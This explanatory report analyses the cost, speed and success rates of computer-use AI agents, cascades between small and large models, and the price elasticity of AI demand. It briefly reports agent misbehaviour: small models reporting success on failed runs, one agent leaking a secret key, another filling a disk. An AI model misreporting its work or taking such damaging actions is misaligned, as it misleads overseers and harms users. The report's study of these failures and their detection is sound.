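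MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, has a low cost in the last column, but it completed only about one task in twenty and would probably fail the others however often it tried. A person paid $40 an hour would do the median task for $64, less than the price of a single attempt by Opus 4.8. Agents had trouble with long tasks regardless of price. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes.

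By September the costs were much lower. Aggarwal and colleagues tested 21 configurations on 52 of these tasks, and eight were on the joint frontier:

| Model and reasoning setting | Partial score | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 76.9% | 20.6 min | $8.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 75.0% | 15.2 min | $7.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 68.2% | 15.1 min | $6.34 |
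| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 67.2% | 13.8 min | $6.52 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 60.2% | 51.0 min | $5.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 59.9% | 34.2 min | $2.92 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 35.3% | 23.1 min | $1.88 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal | 34.0% | 25.3 min | $0.39 |

Epoch AI's chart of the public OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard counts only fully completed tasks. Astra's 76.9% includes partial credit, so it is better compared with Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% than with its completion rate of 20.6%. Even this is only a loose comparison, because the tasks and harnesses differ. Astra fully completed the same 13 of the 52 tasks, or a quarter, at all four settings.

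Astra's attempts took about 15 minutes, on tasks that typically take a person an hour and a half. But most left part of the task undone, and someone would have to check which part. The results also show that short tests reveal little about how well an agent does long tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort tied for the top score on OSWorld but scored less than half as much as Astra on these longer tasks.

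### Few steps because the agent gave up

A low step count can also mean that an agent quit before finishing the task. *HEALTHADMINBENCH* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 135 hospital office tasks, such as appealing an insurer's refusal to pay. The agents worked in imitations of a patient-records system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. A task counted as complete only if every part was correct. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's computer-use tools, completed 36.3% of the tasks.

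A low step count can mean that an agent works efficiently or that it gives up early. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the fewest steps and completed about 12% of the tasks. Bedi and colleagues read its records and found that it tended to give up when it ran into difficulty, whereas other models kept trying until they ran out of steps. GPT-5.4 also took few steps, but because it often combined several operations into one. Most of the agents cost about the same per task, except Opus 4.6 in the researchers' own harness, which cost far more. The researchers left the two agents with vendors' tools out of this comparison because their costs were not comparable.

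If a model cannot do a task, stopping after ten steps is cheaper than stopping after a hundred, and it improves the model's efficiency score in *OSWorld-Human*. Stopping early helps only if the agent could not have finished the task and reports that it failed.

### Remedies and what they save

Grouping several operations into one step is the best-tested way to save time. For example, an agent can click on a field, type a name and press Enter from a single screenshot. In the sequences of human actions that Abhyankar and colleagues recorded, grouping cut spreadsheet tasks from 13.2 steps to 4.5. Chrome tasks fell only from 5.8 to 4.3, because new pages and windows keep appearing and the agent has to look at them before it can continue.

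When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted Astra to one operation per step, its score stayed the same but its time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Grouping several operations into one step made Kimi K3 faster at its low and maximum settings but slower at its high setting. Grouping saves much more time than money. In XLANG Lab's tests, it roughly halved the number of steps for both Opus models but cut their costs by only 5% to 6%.

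Another approach is to give the model less to read. Many programs can supply a text description of what is on the screen, called an accessibility tree, but it may be very long. *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that shorten such descriptions. One of them, Prune4Web, filters web pages of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, with over 500 elements, down to fewer than 20 candidates for the next click. Methods that zoom in on parts of a screenshot can instead raise the cost, and one called RegionFocus made whole runs about two thirds more expensive.

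The evidence on whether text descriptions help is mixed. For Agent S2, generating the accessibility tree took 3 to 26 seconds each time. Using the tree lengthened a spreadsheet task from 14 steps to the limit of 50 but shortened an image-editing task from 49 steps to 17. Abhyankar and colleagues tried only one task per application, so these differences may be due to chance. In Bedi and colleagues' larger test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 51.9% of tasks with the tree and 14.8% with screenshots. But the test used imitation websites that label every button clearly and consistently, which real hospital systems rarely do.

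Shortening the history keeps late steps from growing slower. The harness for Kimi K3 keeps only the three latest screenshots and turns earlier steps into text. But dropping old images can invalidate the cache, and the agent may later need the information they held. Bedi and colleagues' agents saw only their recent steps and a notepad, and often failed to write down details that they needed for a later form. Some methods compress the model's key-value states instead. Bai, Yuan and colleagues report that one such method, ST-Lite, let the model write 2.45 times as fast but complete whole tasks only 1.4 times as fast.

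The largest savings come from replacing clicks with commands or programs. The survey describes ActionEngine, which turns frequent sequences of clicks into reusable programs. It cut model calls per task from 10.2 to 1.8 and cost from $0.71 to $0.06, but the time only halved, from 238 to 118 seconds. GPT-5.5's low token use on OSWorld 2.0 may have a similar cause, since 78% of its activity involved code, files and programming interfaces, against about 37% for Opus 4.7. It did worse when a requirement was visible only on the screen. The choice of method also affects speed within a spreadsheet. Astra took 97 seconds to clean up a column of film titles row by row in one run, and 40 seconds in another run when it filled the whole column with one formula.

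All these methods remove work, but more checking can also be worth the time it takes. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) changed the reflection call so that the model describes what has changed on the screen before judging whether the action worked. Across four models, the average success rate on OSWorld rose from 42% to 48% and the time per task rose by 16%, so the time per completed task hardly changed.

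### Live websites and real users

Researchers remove much of what slows agents down in practice to make their timings repeatable. Aggarwal and colleagues excluded 74 of the 369 OSWorld tasks because at least one reviewer thought they depended on live public services, which can change, go offline or block an agent. OSWorld 2.0 replaces such services with 31 websites that the researchers run. Bedi and colleagues left out login codes, tests that keep out automated visitors, and sessions that expire. On the open web, each of these can add several steps or stop an agent altogether, and slow pages lengthen every step.

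The timed tests also leave out real users. In OSWorld 2.0, a language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions, and only six of the 108 tasks test whether the agent asks when it should. A real user may take an hour to reply, and by then the cache has expired and the session may have too. Timing also ends when the agent stops, so it excludes the time a person spends reading and correcting the result.

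Benchmark times and token bills also leave out the work of repairing damage, since researchers can simply reset the machine. In XLANG Lab's tests, one agent published a project together with a secret access key, and another used up the remaining space on a disk with audio files. On a real computer, the owner would have had to replace the key and free up the disk.

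## Experiments that give routine steps to a smaller model

Most agents call the same model at every step, whether they are closing a pop-up window or looking for an error in a spreadsheet. If a small model could handle the easy steps, an agent would save money and time by calling a large model only for the hard ones. Engineers call this a cascade, in which the small model acts by default and the large one takes over when needed.

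A cascade works best if the small model's failures are concentrated at a few moments that a program can recognise. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that they are. With EvoCUA-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for computer use, failed runs were 2.8 times as long as successful ones and contained many more repeated actions.

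A model that lacks the ability to do a task will also repeat steps without making progress, so a long failure doesn't prove that only a few steps were hard. When the small model lacks the ability, the large model has to do most of the task. How often this happens depends on the work. Alazraki and colleagues compared models of 4 and 32 billion parameters on search and coding tasks. The small model had about 90% of the large one's success rate on tasks that take people a few seconds, but only about 21% on the hardest tasks, which take people up to an hour.

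### Two detectors and a verifier

In Wei and colleagues' cascade, the small model writes a short explanation with each action. After every step, two small classifiers read the latest explanation and action, and those from up to five earlier steps. Both classifiers are versions of ModernBERT, a text model with 149 million parameters, and neither takes the screen as input.

The stuck detector estimates the probability that the agent is making no progress. In one run, for example, the agent spent several steps trying to close a menu when it should have been looking for the purchase button. If the estimate reaches a set threshold, the large model takes the next step. The harness rewrites the small model's recent explanations and actions in the large model's format so the large model can continue from there.

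The milestone detector estimates whether the agent has completed part of the task, such as finding the right section of a report before inserting a table. Its input includes the user's instruction, because the same action may be progress in one task and a mistake in another. When the estimate reaches a second threshold, a stronger model compares the current screenshot with the one from the last confirmed milestone and reviews the actions in between. If the agent has made progress and the result fits the instruction, the small model continues. Otherwise, the large model takes over.

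The thresholds set the balance between cost and success. Lowering the first threshold brings in the large model sooner but causes more false alarms, and lowering the second adds checks.

To train the detectors, Wei and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the steps of 300 recorded runs five times. A step counted as stuck, or as a milestone, if GPT-5.2 marked it that way in at least three of the five passes, and as a negative example if it never did. The researchers discarded steps marked in only one or two passes. On runs held back for testing, the stuck detector found 92% of the stuck steps, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The milestone detector found only 65% of the milestones, and 59% of the steps it flagged were milestones. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers appear to have used the same test runs to choose the final version of each detector.

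### Success, cost and speed

Wei and colleagues tested the cascade on OSWorld's desktop tasks and on WebArena, a set of browser tasks. The last column shows how many of the steps the large model took.

| OSWorld | Success | Cost per task | Seconds per call | Large model's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 43.3% | $0.022 | 2.6 | none |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.8% | $0.018 | 3.9 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.1% | $0.881 | 6.4 | all |
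| Kimi K2.5 | 60.1% | $0.132 | 8.3 | all |
| EvoCUA-8B + Sonnet 4.5 | 55.4% | $0.224 | 4.1 | 39% |
| EvoCUA-8B + Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | $0.051 | 4.5 | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B + Sonnet 4.5 | 54.3% | $0.423 | 5.2 | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B + Kimi K2.5 | 59.3% | $0.078 | 6.5 | 63% |

| WebArena | Success | Cost per task | Seconds per call | Large model's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek-32B | 30.3% | $0.005 | 3.9 | none |
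| gpt-oss-20b | 37.6% | $0.001 | 6.9 | none |
| GPT-5 mini | 55.0% | $0.053 | 11.1 | all |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.1% | $0.335 | 19.6 | all |
| gpt-oss-20b + GPT-5 mini | 51.3% | $0.027 | 8.5 | 69% |
| gpt-oss-20b + GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | $0.211 | 12.2 | 67% |
| AgentTrek-32B + GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | $0.028 | 9.4 | 60% |
| AgentTrek-32B + GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | $0.208 | 13.4 | 56% |

Pairing EvoCUA-8B with Sonnet 4.5 saves the most money, 74.6%, and pairing it with Kimi K2.5 saves the most time, 45.8% per call. But the cascade with Kimi took more steps than Kimi alone, so if each step needs one call, a whole task takes about 39% less time.

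The 74.6% saving is largely due to the high price of Sonnet 4.5. Kimi K2.5 on its own was cheaper than either cascade with Sonnet and completed more tasks, so a firm would have saved more by changing its large model than by adding detectors to Sonnet. With Kimi as the large model, the best cascade cut the cost by 61% but lowered the success rate by two percentage points. If that drop is real and each failure costs more than about $2.40 to fix, Kimi alone is still cheaper per completed task. But the drop is only about seven tasks and could be due to chance.

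The large model took 56% to 69% of the steps on WebArena, which doesn't fit the idea that only a few steps are hard, at least for small models as weak as these.

Wei and colleagues also tried calling the large model for a check every three, five or seven steps instead of using the detectors. With the best of these schedules, the agent completed 55.1% of the OSWorld tasks at $0.07, against 58.2% at $0.05 with the detectors. On WebArena, it completed 52.5% at $0.24, against 58.8% at $0.21. WebArena runs last only about ten steps, so a fixed schedule can easily miss the moment when a check would help. The schedules replaced both detectors at once, so the comparison doesn't show whether checks at learned milestones are better than checks at regular intervals when the stuck detector is still running.

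### Comparison with random handover

A cascade should at least do better than giving randomly chosen tasks to the large model, and in Wei and colleagues' tests it did. The cascade completed 58% of the OSWorld tasks at $0.051 per task. Giving about a quarter of the tasks, chosen at random, to Kimi and the rest to EvoCUA-8B would have cost the same and completed about 48%.

In a later test, reported in *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage. They ran the published detectors with EvoCUA-8B and a much stronger large model, Claude Opus 5, on 262 OSWorld tasks. The cascade completed 58.4% of tasks at $0.28 per task. Random handover completed 60.0% at $0.30, though its small model had a planner's help. Opus 5 alone completed 72.9% at $0.51. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and different thresholds might have improved the cascade's result. Still, the detectors'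 value in the first test doesn't carry over to every large model.

The paper's own method, LEASH, compares the small model's internal activity with records of its past successes and failures. If the current state looks more like the failures, Opus 5 takes over for the rest of the task. The small model continues to monitor the task, and when the small model's uncertainty is high, Opus 5 has to reconsider its next action with more reasoning. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model, LEASH completed 73.7% of the tasks at $0.41, which matches Opus 5 at a 19% lower cost.

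The saving is modest partly because Opus 5 also plans each task and checks progress. When the small model took every action, each task cost $0.137 with this help, and the model completed 41% of the tasks, compared with 37% without it. The reconsidered actions may also partly explain the match with Opus 5, which did not reconsider its actions when it worked alone. The warning signal is weak. For two other small models, it ranked a failing part of a run above a successful one only 58% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

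### Choosing a model before work begins

A system can avoid handovers altogether by choosing one model for the whole task. Alazraki and colleagues did this with an auction among their four Qwen3 models. Each model bids by writing a short plan for the task, and the system scores each plan as follows:

cost = weight × the model's price per token × length of the plan

value = weight × unpredictability of the plan's wording + weighted sum of the four models' scores for it

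The method considers plan length because earlier work found that long plans tend to lead to long and less reliable runs. The model with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally. Cheaper models can then revise their plans after seeing winning and losing bids from similar past tasks. The final winner carries out its plan.

The auction completed 67.3% of the search tasks and 61.1% of the coding tasks, compared with 63.8% and 58.4% for the largest model alone. It used the largest model 52% less and cut costs by 35%, while the bidding added less than 1%. The cost figures are per token, so the saving per task may differ.

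Other routers did worse. One that ran models in turn until it accepted an answer completed 50.4% of the coding tasks and cost more per token than the largest model. Failed agent runs are long, so paying for several quickly cancels the saving from using smaller models.

Alazraki and colleagues tested the auction on search and coding rather than computer use, and even their largest model was small by frontier standards, so their result doesn't show how well an auction would work with a frontier model among the bidders. The auction also can't respond to problems that appear only after work begins. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) bases the timing of a handover on whether the small model's run can still be recovered. In Wang and colleagues' tests, choosing only at the start gave 59.9% success at $0.31, while choosing only during the run gave 71.7% at $0.42, a large gain for 11 cents.

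### Small models trained for computer use

Another approach is to train a small model for one kind of work so well that it rarely needs help. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes a Microsoft model with 7 billion parameters that operates a web browser from screenshots. The researchers had larger models attempt tasks on live websites, used other models to reject bad attempts, and trained Fara-7B to imitate the 145,000 that remained. Each one cost about $1 to produce.

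On WebVoyager, a set of browsing tasks, Fara-7B completed 73.5% of tasks at $0.025 per task, and an agent based on GPT-5 completed 91.1% at $0.316. Both took about 17 actions per task, but the GPT-5 agent produced 12 times as many tokens. These success rates come from an automated judge, while human graders put Fara-7B's at 62%.

Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (*Fara-1.5*, 2026) trained its successors, three models of different sizes, on runs by GPT-5.4. They barred GPT-5.4 from shortcuts that a small model could not copy, such as typing complicated web addresses to skip several pages. They also rejected correct runs that wasted steps or took irreversible actions without the user's approval.

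| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 24.1% |
| Fara1.5-4B | 80.8% | 57.3% | 27.4% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 86.6% | 63.4% | 32.3% |
| Fara1.5-27B | 89.3% | 72.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (teacher) | 93.4% | 83.4% | 57.4% |

The 27-billion-parameter model scores close to its teacher on WebVoyager but 17 points behind on WebTailBench, which contains less common tasks such as job applications and comparison shopping. Models of every size also succeeded less often on longer runs. Awadallah and colleagues don't give a cost per task. Training the 9-billion-parameter model took 32 Nvidia B200 chips about four days. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that comes to roughly $9,000, excluding the cost of the training data.

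Other small models also score well on desktop benchmarks, but those scores may not carry over to new tasks. H Company's *Holo3* (2026) reports 78.85% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, for a model that uses 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters at a time. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested small models on a new set of desktop tasks. EvoCUA-8B, which had scored 46.1% on OSWorld, completed 10.9% of them, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B fell from 52.3% to 5.7%.

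This matters for cascades too, because EvoCUA-8B was the small model in several of the tests above. If it completes only a tenth of a firm's tasks, the large model has to take over nearly all the others, and the firm also pays for the small model's wasted steps.

### Unnoticed drift and the cost of detection

Wei and colleagues found that many of the small model's failed runs ended with the model reporting success. It had, for instance, opened the wrong page or changed the wrong setting, and then continued sensibly from there. The stuck detector misses these failures because each step looks like progress.

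The milestone checks are meant to catch this drift, but the detector misses about a third of the milestones. It also reads only what the small model writes, so any mistake in the model's description of the screen is passed on to the detector. Checks by a frontier model can fail too. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the small model had to put certain photos into an archive and produced the wrong archive, even though Opus 5 was checking its progress against a plan. Some cascades, as in *AgentCollab* (2026), instead have the small model report its own progress, which is unlikely to help when the model hasn't detected its own error. All these methods look for failure to do the task, so detecting harmful actions requires different monitors.

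Running a detector takes little time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) estimates that a small classifier takes about 30 milliseconds per decision and a language model about 500. Over 20 steps, the classifier would take about 0.6 seconds and the language model about 10.

The handover can cost far more, because the large model has no cached copy of the steps the small model took. If Opus 5.5 took over at step 15 of the 30-step example and received the full history, it would read 26,500 fresh tokens. That would cost 10.6 cents, about as much as seven average steps. Passing on only the recent steps is cheaper, but the large model may then lack information it needs.

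Hosting the small model also costs money, even when it is idle. The estimates by Wei and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues leave out this cost because they use market prices per token for the small models. In *AgentFloor* (2026), a model with 26 billion parameters matched GPT-5 on 30 short tool-use tasks. Per completed task, it cost about a fifteenth as much as GPT-5 when run on a Mac, and about a third as much when run on a rented cloud chip.

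### Whether falling prices make cascades pointless

LEASH saves about 10 cents per task compared with Opus 5. If building and maintaining it costs $10,000, it pays for itself after about 100,000 tasks. But Epoch AI estimates that prices for the same performance have fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, after a year the saving would be less than a cent per task.

Cheap models from the leading laboratories already do better than these cascades on short desktop tasks. In Aggarwal and colleagues' timed tests, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 81.6% at $0.03 per task and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at $0.11. Those scores include partial credit and LEASH's 73.7% does not, but LEASH cost far more, at $0.41 per task.

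A firm could build a cascade from the newer models, with Luna acting first and GPT-6 Astra taking over. If a perfect detector passed on only the roughly 18% of tasks that Luna fails, and Astra did them at its low setting for $0.53 each, the average cost would be about $0.13 per task. That is slightly more than using Gemini 3.8 Flash for everything.

Cascades could save more money on longer tasks. Astra's cheapest setting cost $6.34 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0, so a 19% saving would be about $1.20. But small models do worst on long tasks, and neither Wei and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested their cascades on such tasks.

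## Records of use as prices fell

When the price of an agent's actions falls, a customer can keep the saving or buy more actions. Total spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price halves, for example, use has to more than double for spending to rise.

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand:

elasticity = change in log(use) ÷ change in log(price)

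Price elasticity is, for small changes, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. It is normally negative, because people buy more when the price falls. At an elasticity of −1, use grows just enough to keep spending constant. The table shows what happens to spending when the price halves and when it falls 13-fold, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly decline at a fixed level of performance.

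| Elasticity | Use after the price halves | Spending after the price halves | Spending after a 13-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | × 1.4 | × 0.7 | × 0.3 |
| −1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| −1.1 | × 2.1 | × 1.07 | × 1.3 |
| −1.5 | × 2.8 | × 1.4 | × 3.6 |

In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption soared after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for each task (Fortune, 2026). The Jevons paradox is a rise in the total use of a resource after people learn to use it more efficiently. For AI, the resource is computing. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition for the paradox in a competitive market, where price equals cost. Greater efficiency increases total computing use if the price elasticity of demand is below −1, meaning that a 1% fall in price increases demand for AI by more than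 1%. Total spending then rises too, because it equals the cost of all the computing used.

Growth in token use is therefore not enough to show the paradox, since almost any price cut increases sales. Phillips reports that people have largely dismissed the fall in AI prices by citing Jevons, because token use keeps growing quickly. But AI companies' revenue depends on spending, which grows only if token use rises by a larger factor than prices fall. Spending and computing can also move in different directions if a company cuts its price by accepting a smaller margin. Each token still takes as much computing as before, so any extra use increases total computing, even if spending falls.

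### Rising use and flat spending

Ramp's records cover more than 85,000 US businesses and over-represent start-ups and technology firms. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that these businesses' average monthly spending on tokens grew 13-fold from January 2025 to January 2026. In April, Ramp (2026) reported that monthly AI spending had quadrupled in the year to February. This second increase is probably smaller because it includes subscriptions, which cost the same regardless of use.

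The pattern changed in August and September 2026. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that token use had risen while spending on tokens stayed flat, which Ramp had never seen. October was similar. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending reached a new peak but grew by only 1.65%, while the average price per million tokens fell by 21% in a month. If the two figures cover the same month and the same purchases, token use grew by about 29%.

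These totals depend largely on the 1% of businesses that account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, firms in the top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, compared with $801 for the top 10% and $16.32 for the median firm.

Ramp's first figures for a month can be far too low. In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that spending per employee in the top 1% had fallen by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205, but warned that many engineers take holidays in August. Ramp had already raised its July figure from about $7,400 because more transactions had come in. Later data, reported in SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), put July at $9,873, a third above the first estimate. These data also showed a larger August fall, of 13%, but by October the top 1% were spending more than in July.

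Anthropic's accounts show a slowdown at about the same time. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.95 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, most of it from token use. But quarterly revenue growth fell from about 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) adds that the company returned to an operating loss. SaaStr calculates that revenue grew by about 18% a month from May to July, but by only 3% to 4% a month in August and September.

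SaaStr, an investor's blog, attributes the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth more to price cuts than to summer holidays. It cites an estimate that the cuts cost Anthropic about $600 million in the third quarter, based on the website ZeroHedge's reading of the company's filing. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so the cuts would explain about 40% of the $1.4 billion difference. Anthropic's cuts can't explain the August fall at Ramp's heaviest spenders, because the first came on 1 September, but OpenAI's cuts of 30 July might.

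### Price, better models and the token count

Elasticity describes how use responds to price when everything else stays the same. In 2026 the models, the products and the meaning of an average token all changed along with the price, so these records don't measure elasticity, even though flat spending is consistent with a value of −1.

An agent rereads its history at every step, and the count includes these cached tokens. As tasks get longer, the number of tokens therefore grows faster than the number of actions, which may explain some of October's 29%.

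The choice of model also changes the average price. Some firms told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the company-wide default. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September. Earlier in the year, customers seem to have moved to more expensive models. Silicon Data's Token Expenditure Index, which is a volume-weighted average price, had doubled since late 2025 when Fortune reported on it in June. Fortune described this as a doubling of spending on language models, but the index does not measure how many tokens customers bought.

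Spending can also grow quickly while the average price stays the same. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers paid about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens throughout 2025, before caching discounts. The median capability of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on Artificial Analysis' scale. If Ramp's customers also paid a steady price that year, their 13-fold growth in spending came from better models and new products, not cheaper tokens. The two explanations overlap, though, because selling a better model at the same price lowers the price of a given level of capability.

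Analysts cited by Fortune similarly say that firms upgrade to the newest model instead of saving money with an older one, then give it harder tasks that take more tokens. But in the summer, Claude Fable 5 was the best model available and cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* concluded that most businesses did not think it was worth the extra money. Frontier models' share of spending still rose from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released better and in some cases cheaper models.

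Growth in new uses can hide a decline in old ones. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but they were spending less than at their summer peak. Customer support teams' share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, possibly because they had introduced chatbots. Kharazian expects such work to rely on cheaper and faster models. Lower prices may have made these chatbots affordable, but we can't tell from spending records whether firms would have bought them anyway.

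### Estimates of elasticity

A better estimate needs different prices for the same product. On OpenRouter, several companies host the same open-weight model and charge different prices for it. Demirer and colleagues compared how many tokens each host sold per day, using 32,539 observations and allowing for differences in speed and maximum prompt length.

Across all the models together, the elasticity was −0.55. That understates the response to price, because better models both cost more and attract more use. Comparing each model only with itself gave an estimate of −1.08. The most careful estimate was −1.11, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.5 to −0.7. It is based on how a host's sales change when its price changes relative to other hosts of the same model on the same day.

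The whole market's response is probably weaker. When a customer moves from an expensive host to a cheap one, total use doesn't change. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They leave the longer run open, since firms need time to decide what to use AI for. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi also estimated an elasticity of almost exactly −1 on OpenRouter, and found that price explained only 18% of the variation in a given model's use.

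Records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, suggest that many firms don't shop around for models. In mid-2025 about half of the firms there used a single model, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their tokens. But the only widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so the records could hardly have shown firms switching providers. Kharazian told Phillips that billions of dollars of spending can move from one provider to another within a month of a new model's release.

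New models seldom produced a sudden jump in total use on OpenRouter, where token volume mostly kept to its steep upward trend through the big releases of 2025. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from xAI. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, customers' use of it rose by almost as many tokens as their use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, and use of other companies' models hardly changed.

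A temporary discount in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment, because GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at full price and served as a comparison. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter's customers could buy GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra at half price. OpenAI also cut its own prices, three weeks after the models' launch according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Those cuts took effect on 30 July, and from then on Luna was 90% cheaper than before and Terra 60% cheaper. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* gives the change in tokens, and the last two columns are derived from it.

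| Model | Price cut | Daily tokens | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | × 13.8 | × 1.4 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60% | × 5.6 | × 2.2 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | none |

Spending on both discounted models rose, but they are only two of many on the market. Their combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose by 7.1 percentage points, with about three quarters of the gain coming from other companies' models. Total use of those companies' models still rose slightly, so their smaller share doesn't prove that customers left them, though their use might have grown faster without the discount. Some customers may also have switched to OpenRouter from buying directly from OpenAI.

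When the discount ended, the price of both models doubled, yet average use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. At an elasticity of −1.1, use should have fallen by about half. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models kept using them, so those who stayed must have been much heavier users than average. The discount may have persuaded them to try the models, but after it ended their use was growing for other reasons. Six days is also too short to show whether they would return to something cheaper.

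### Agents in use

Few companies publish how many agents they run. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform in August 2026. If each took one action every ten seconds, they would take almost 11 million actions an hour.

OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, that would pay for about 2,550 of the 30-step tasks, or 77,000 actions. Over 21 working days, that is about $50,000, five times what Ramp's top 1% of firms spend per employee in a month and about 3,000 times what the median firm spends. OpenAI's real cost is lower because it runs its own models and doesn't pay itself a margin. Its researchers are an extreme case, so they are a poor guide to agent use elsewhere.

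Agents for consumers have also spread since the summer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with the company's Muse agent in a month and a half. OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots, in September, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. These agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases. The number of accounts doesn't show how many agents are working at any moment. Someone on a flat subscription doesn't pay for each action, so if tokens become cheaper, the company gets the saving first and can decide whether to allow more use.

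Business use still follows the working week. If agents worked around the clock, each day would account for about 14% of the week's tokens. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Sunday's share among Ramp's customers was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and had fallen to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card purchases. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

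That contradicts SaaStr's claim that a few hundred companies with agents running around the clock provide most of the leading laboratories' revenue. The heaviest users dominate the token count, so if their agents worked all weekend, Sunday's share should be high. But the daily figures don't rule out long unsupervised runs on weekdays. In those figures, an agent that works from five in the afternoon until midnight would look the same as one that a person watches all morning.

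### When a task is worth attempting

One way in which cheaper actions increase use is by making more tasks worth trying. Someone who weighs costs against benefits will give an agent a task if the expected value is greater than the expected cost. In the notation of the first section, an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and takes *h* to check, and a failure costs *u* to undo. If success is worth *v*, the attempt pays when

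*p* × *v* > *c* + *h* + (1 − *p*) × *u*

Cheaper tokens make it worthwhile to try attempts that will probably fail, but only where checking is cheap too. Suppose a task is worth $20, and checking and undoing cost nothing. At $0.62 per attempt, the agent needs to succeed just over 3% of the time to break even. At $0.032, the price with GPT-5.6 Luna, it needs to succeed only 0.16% of the time. But if checking each attempt takes $5 of a person's time, the required success rate is 28% at the higher price and 25% at the lower one.

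Lower prices also make it worthwhile to do many small tasks of low value. OpenAI says that its July price cuts made high-volume work economical at a much greater scale. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* gives an example from a company that makes neuroscience software. The company wanted to know how often researchers reuse shared datasets, which meant having a model read about 10,000 papers. This would have cost several thousand dollars in March 2026, but in August a model of the same ability could do it for a little over $100, or about a cent per paper. The company could now have the model read every paper instead of a sample.

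A study of smart contracts by Anthropic and the research programme MATS shows that the rule applies where the odds of finding a flaw are very low. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and a flaw in one may let an outsider take the money. In December 2025 the researchers reported that agents had searched 2,849 new contracts for flaws in a simulation. Schneier on Security's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025) gives the average cost as $1.22 per contract. The search with GPT-5 cost $3,476 in total and found two unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated money. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* gives the net gain as $109 per flaw.

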